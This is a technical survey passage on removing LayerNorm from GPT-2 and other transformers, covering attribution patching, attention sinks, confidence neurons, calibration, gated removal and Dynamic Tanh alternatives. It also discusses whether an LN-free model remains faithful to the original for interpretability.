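Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 indirect-object prompts, replacing the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's, so a positive difference would mean that removing LN had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no detectable improvement. They conclude that other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax and the MLP activation functions, limit the method.

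This is good evidence that LayerNorm was not the main source of error in the places tested, but every patch had at least one complete block after it. The derivative of the final normalization could still be the main source of error for a patch made after the last block, where nothing else nonlinear remains. Removing LayerNorm may also have made attention harder to approximate. Without it, doubling the lengths of the two vectors in an attention score quadruples the part of the score that depends on both, whereas LayerNorm would have left that part unchanged. The experiment doesn't test Nanda's suggestion to keep the original model and freeze its scales only in the backward pass.

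### First tokens and attention sinks

In the original GPT-2 Medium, an attention head in layer 3 increases the length of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. In the LN-free version, the first token's vector length stays between 300 and 500 at every layer. The auxiliary loss encourages this change, but it also appeared in runs without that loss.

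Baroni and colleagues also counted the heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention. The share of such heads fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so most attention sinks remain without the unusually long vector. This agrees with the results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained models from scratch that had small activations but many sinks.

The first token's vector shrinks, which fits both accounts of massive activations. In the gradient account of Chen, Lin and Yao, a long vector protects the first token from large gradients, but it can't do this when the scale is constant. The forward pass provides an equally simple explanation, since LayerNorm removes the vector's length from the next branch's input and a constant scale leaves it in. The LN-free models can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing the input-dependent scale changes both passes at once.

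### Confidence and calibration

After LayerNorm is removed, the confidence neurons of GPT-2 Medium keep their long output vectors and still write to directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, but they no longer have any effect. In the original model, replacing the activations of the three strongest with their averages lowers the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% and changes the loss by about 0.1%. In the LN-free model, the same replacement changes neither the entropy nor the loss.

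LN-free models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first calibration error as 0.0019, but the confidence interval for that figure is 0.018 to 0.020.) In GPT-2 XL, the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. The XL control had lower entropy than the LN-free model (2.358 against 2.381), so fine-tuning alone can make a model more confident.

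Losing the confidence neurons is an obvious possible cause of the gap in performance. To test this, Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the GPT-2 Small control. Its entropy dropped to the LN-free model's level, about 2.785, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, which was almost all of the original gap. Silencing these neurons could therefore explain the drop in entropy in this model, but not the gap in performance.

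### Why the last normalization is different

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, suggest another source of overconfidence. With a final normalization, training can't reduce the loss by lengthening the last stream vector $h$, because the gradient has no radial part. Without it, and ignoring biases, the radial part is

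$$h^\top\nabla_h\mathcal L=\sum_i p_i z_i-z_y ,$$

where $z_i$ and $p_i$ are the logits and probabilities and $y$ is the correct word. This is the average logit under the model's own prediction minus the correct word's logit. It is negative whenever the correct word has the highest logit, so a gradient step on such a token makes the vector longer and the prediction more confident. Kanavalau and colleagues call this logit chasing.

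Logits of $(6,3,0)$ give probabilities of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. If the first word is correct, the radial part is −0.16, a mild push towards a longer vector. If the second is correct, it is +2.84, a strong push towards a shorter one. These pushes cancel on average when each of the three words is correct as often as the model predicts. The push towards longer vectors on correctly predicted tokens therefore can't by itself explain overconfidence on new text. Something else would have to upset the balance, such as the model having partly memorized its training set.

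Logits did grow rapidly when they trained small models without a final normalization. Adding a loss that pulls the scale of $h$ towards a fixed target,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,(s(h)-s_{\text{target}})^2,$$

largely stopped the growth. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues makes the scales of different tokens agree but does not tie them to an absolute value.

### Removing all the scales through one gate

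Kanavalau and colleagues also replaced the long removal schedule with a gradual transition. For RMSNorm, each layer computes

$$g\,\frac{h}{r(h)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,h\odot\tilde\gamma ,$$

where one gate $g$, shared by all the layers, falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. The constant $c$ takes the place of the inverse scale, and $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of the gain. They choose $c$ to minimize the squared difference between the two terms, which at unit gain gives

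$$c=\frac{\mathbb E[r]}{\mathbb E[r^2]} .$$

This formula gives long vectors a lot of weight. If one token in 512 has ten times the scale of the others, the average scale rises by only 1.8%, but the effective scale $1/c$ rises by 17%.

They tested the gate on RMSNorm models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Tapering every normalization except the last raised the final loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and tapering all of them raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%, excluding one run that went badly. Folding the constants into the weights made the 30-million-parameter model generate text up to 1.18 times as fast.

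They then fine-tuned the four GPT-2 models with a LayerNorm version of the gate. With every normalization removed, the losses on the filtered Pile were 2.842, 2.619, 2.481 and 2.400 from Small to XL. The first three are lower than those of Baroni and colleagues, and the XL loss is nearly equal to theirs. GPT-2 Large had a slightly lower loss than its control.

The biggest difference appeared on the unfiltered Pile, where the gated XL model scored 2.650 and the earlier one scored 130.2. The gated model's gap to the control was 0.18 on this text and 0.018 on the filtered text, so unfamiliar tokens remained a weakness. Keeping the final LayerNorm reduced the gap on the unfiltered text to 0.06. The gated models differ from the earlier ones in the schedule, the constants and the auxiliary loss, so it is unclear which change lowered the score.

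*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses such a model for formal verification, seeking explanations of circuits that a mathematical solver can check. Exact checking uses rational numbers, and the square root in LayerNorm is generally irrational. The paper starts from a GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalizations over 1.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning raised the loss by 0.0087 relative to the model before fine-tuning. Like the first GPT-2 comparison, this figure probably understates the increase caused by removal.

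### Training without normalization from the start

Other researchers replace normalization before training begins. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of trained LayerNorms against their inputs in models for images and speech. Each token gives a straight line with a slope of one over its scale. Tokens with large values have flatter lines, so in the deeper layers all the points together form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points lie in its nearly straight middle. They imitated the curve with a function called Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which acts on each coordinate separately:

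$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta .$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned, and each layer has its own. The Jacobian is diagonal:

$$J_{\mathrm{DyT}}=\mathrm{diag}\big(\gamma_i\,\alpha\,(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x_i))\big).$$

Dynamic Tanh, which applies $\tanh(\alpha x_i)$ to each coordinate before the gain, has no radial projection or shared scale, so changing one input coordinate never affects the other outputs. For $x=(3,1,-1,1)$ with $\alpha=0.5$ and unit gain, the output is $(0.905,\,0.462,\,-0.462,\,0.462)$, and the slopes are 0.090 for the first coordinate and 0.393 for the rest.

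The difference is clearest when a vector has an outlier. In the earlier example, with one coordinate of 300 and 4,095 coordinates of size 1, the outlier causes RMSNorm to divide every coordinate by 4.79. DyT with $\alpha=0.5$ maps the outlier to 1 and the others to 0.462 in magnitude, the same magnitude they would have without it. But small changes to the outlier have almost no effect on DyT's output, because the tanh is nearly flat there.

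Direct logit attribution remains approximate with DyT because no weight matrix can absorb the tanh. Gradient times input doesn't fully recover the output either. In the example, it recovers 85% of the output for the small coordinates and 30% for the large one, though it never sums to zero as it does with LayerNorm. A researcher also can't rotate the residual stream freely, as they can in a folded RMSNorm model, because the tanh acts on each coordinate separately.

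Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The losses with DyT were 1.60, 1.54, 1.50 and 1.45, and those with RMSNorm were never more than 0.01 lower. DyT and RMSNorm models had identical average scores on 15 tasks. To get these results, they had to choose the starting value of $\alpha$ carefully and add a learned multiplier after the embedding.

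Smaller studies found DyT less dependable. In *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026), the variance of activations in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DyT rose sharply as the learning rate increased, while a model with a modified tanh layer trained stably. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports that the loss never fell below its starting value in two of six small Llama-style runs with DyT.

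In the failed runs, many activations were in the flat part of the tanh, where the diagonal Jacobian is almost zero and little gradient gets through. According to the paper, this may be because the MLPs in Llama models multiply two branches and so produce larger values than GPT-2's. DyT's benefit also depended on the amount of data. In one test, DyT did 19.5% better than normalization after training on 1 million tokens but 7.9% worse after 118 million. Limiting the activations seems to reduce overfitting when data is scarce but restrict the model when data is plentiful.

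Two successors to DyT change the shape of the function but keep the Jacobian diagonal. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched many functions and chose $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)$, another S-shaped curve, which outperformed both normalization layers and DyT on images, speech and DNA. The paper attributes the improvement more to better generalization than to a closer fit to the training data.

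*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) instead derives a function from normalization itself. Hold the sum of squares of all the other coordinates at a constant $C$. RMSNorm then maps the remaining coordinate to

$$\sqrt d\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+C}},\qquad\text{with slope}\qquad \sqrt d\,\frac{C}{(x_i^2+C)^{3/2}}=\frac1r\,(1-u_i^2).$$

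The slope is the diagonal entry of the RMSNorm Jacobian at unit gain. An activation of this inverse-square-root form therefore drops the off-diagonal entries of the normalization Jacobian and keeps the diagonal ones to the extent that one constant $C$ suits every token. It flattens out more slowly than DyT's tanh, so it treats outliers more like normalization does.

### Whether an LN-free model is still the same model

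The main objection to removing the scale is that a researcher ends up studying a different model. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 stops working when its scales become constants, so fine-tuning must change the computation. The changes in first tokens, confidence neurons and calibration confirm this.

The fine-tuning uses at most about 1% as much data as the original training and seems to leave much of the model unchanged. The same neurons still have the weights of confidence neurons, most sinks remain, and attribution patching errors follow a similar pattern across layers in both models. This doesn't show that a circuit found in the LN-free model also exists in the original. The direct test would be to find a circuit in the LN-free model and look for it in the original by activation patching, but neither Heimersheim nor Baroni and colleagues report doing this. Training the LN-free model to reproduce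 the original's output probabilities, instead of only to predict text, might keep the two models more similar.

Heimersheim accepts that findings may not transfer and offers the model mainly as an easier object of study in its own right. The difference between GPT-2 and a close variant matters little if the goal is to understand any one capable language model completely, but it matters a great deal when auditing a model that people use.

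The common practice of freezing scales during analysis can hide important effects. In GPT-2 Small, for example, freezing the final scale hides most of what the confidence neurons do. He argues that because models adapt so easily to losing the scale, freezing it probably hides nothing important. But this adaptation shows only that a model can learn to do without the scale, and the original model may still have used it.

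Baroni and colleagues have made more modest claims about the role of LayerNorm in each version of their paper. In the July 2025 preprint, they concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the September 2025 workshop version, they claimed only that it isn't essential for comparable performance. For the ICLR 2026 version, they narrowed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and limited the conclusion to the GPT-2 models they tested. Their conference slides list generalization to other models and the causes of the overconfidence and the instabilities as open questions. They had started on the Pythia models but ran out of time.

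There is little evidence on newer designs. The largest model in any of these removal studies is GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and the largest RMSNorm model has 30 million parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues say they have not tested the large outliers found in modern language models. These outliers could make removal considerably harder. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's scale is around 100 times that of an ordinary token, compared with roughly ten times in GPT-2 Medium, so a constant suited to ordinary tokens would initially be wrong for the first token by a factor of about 100.
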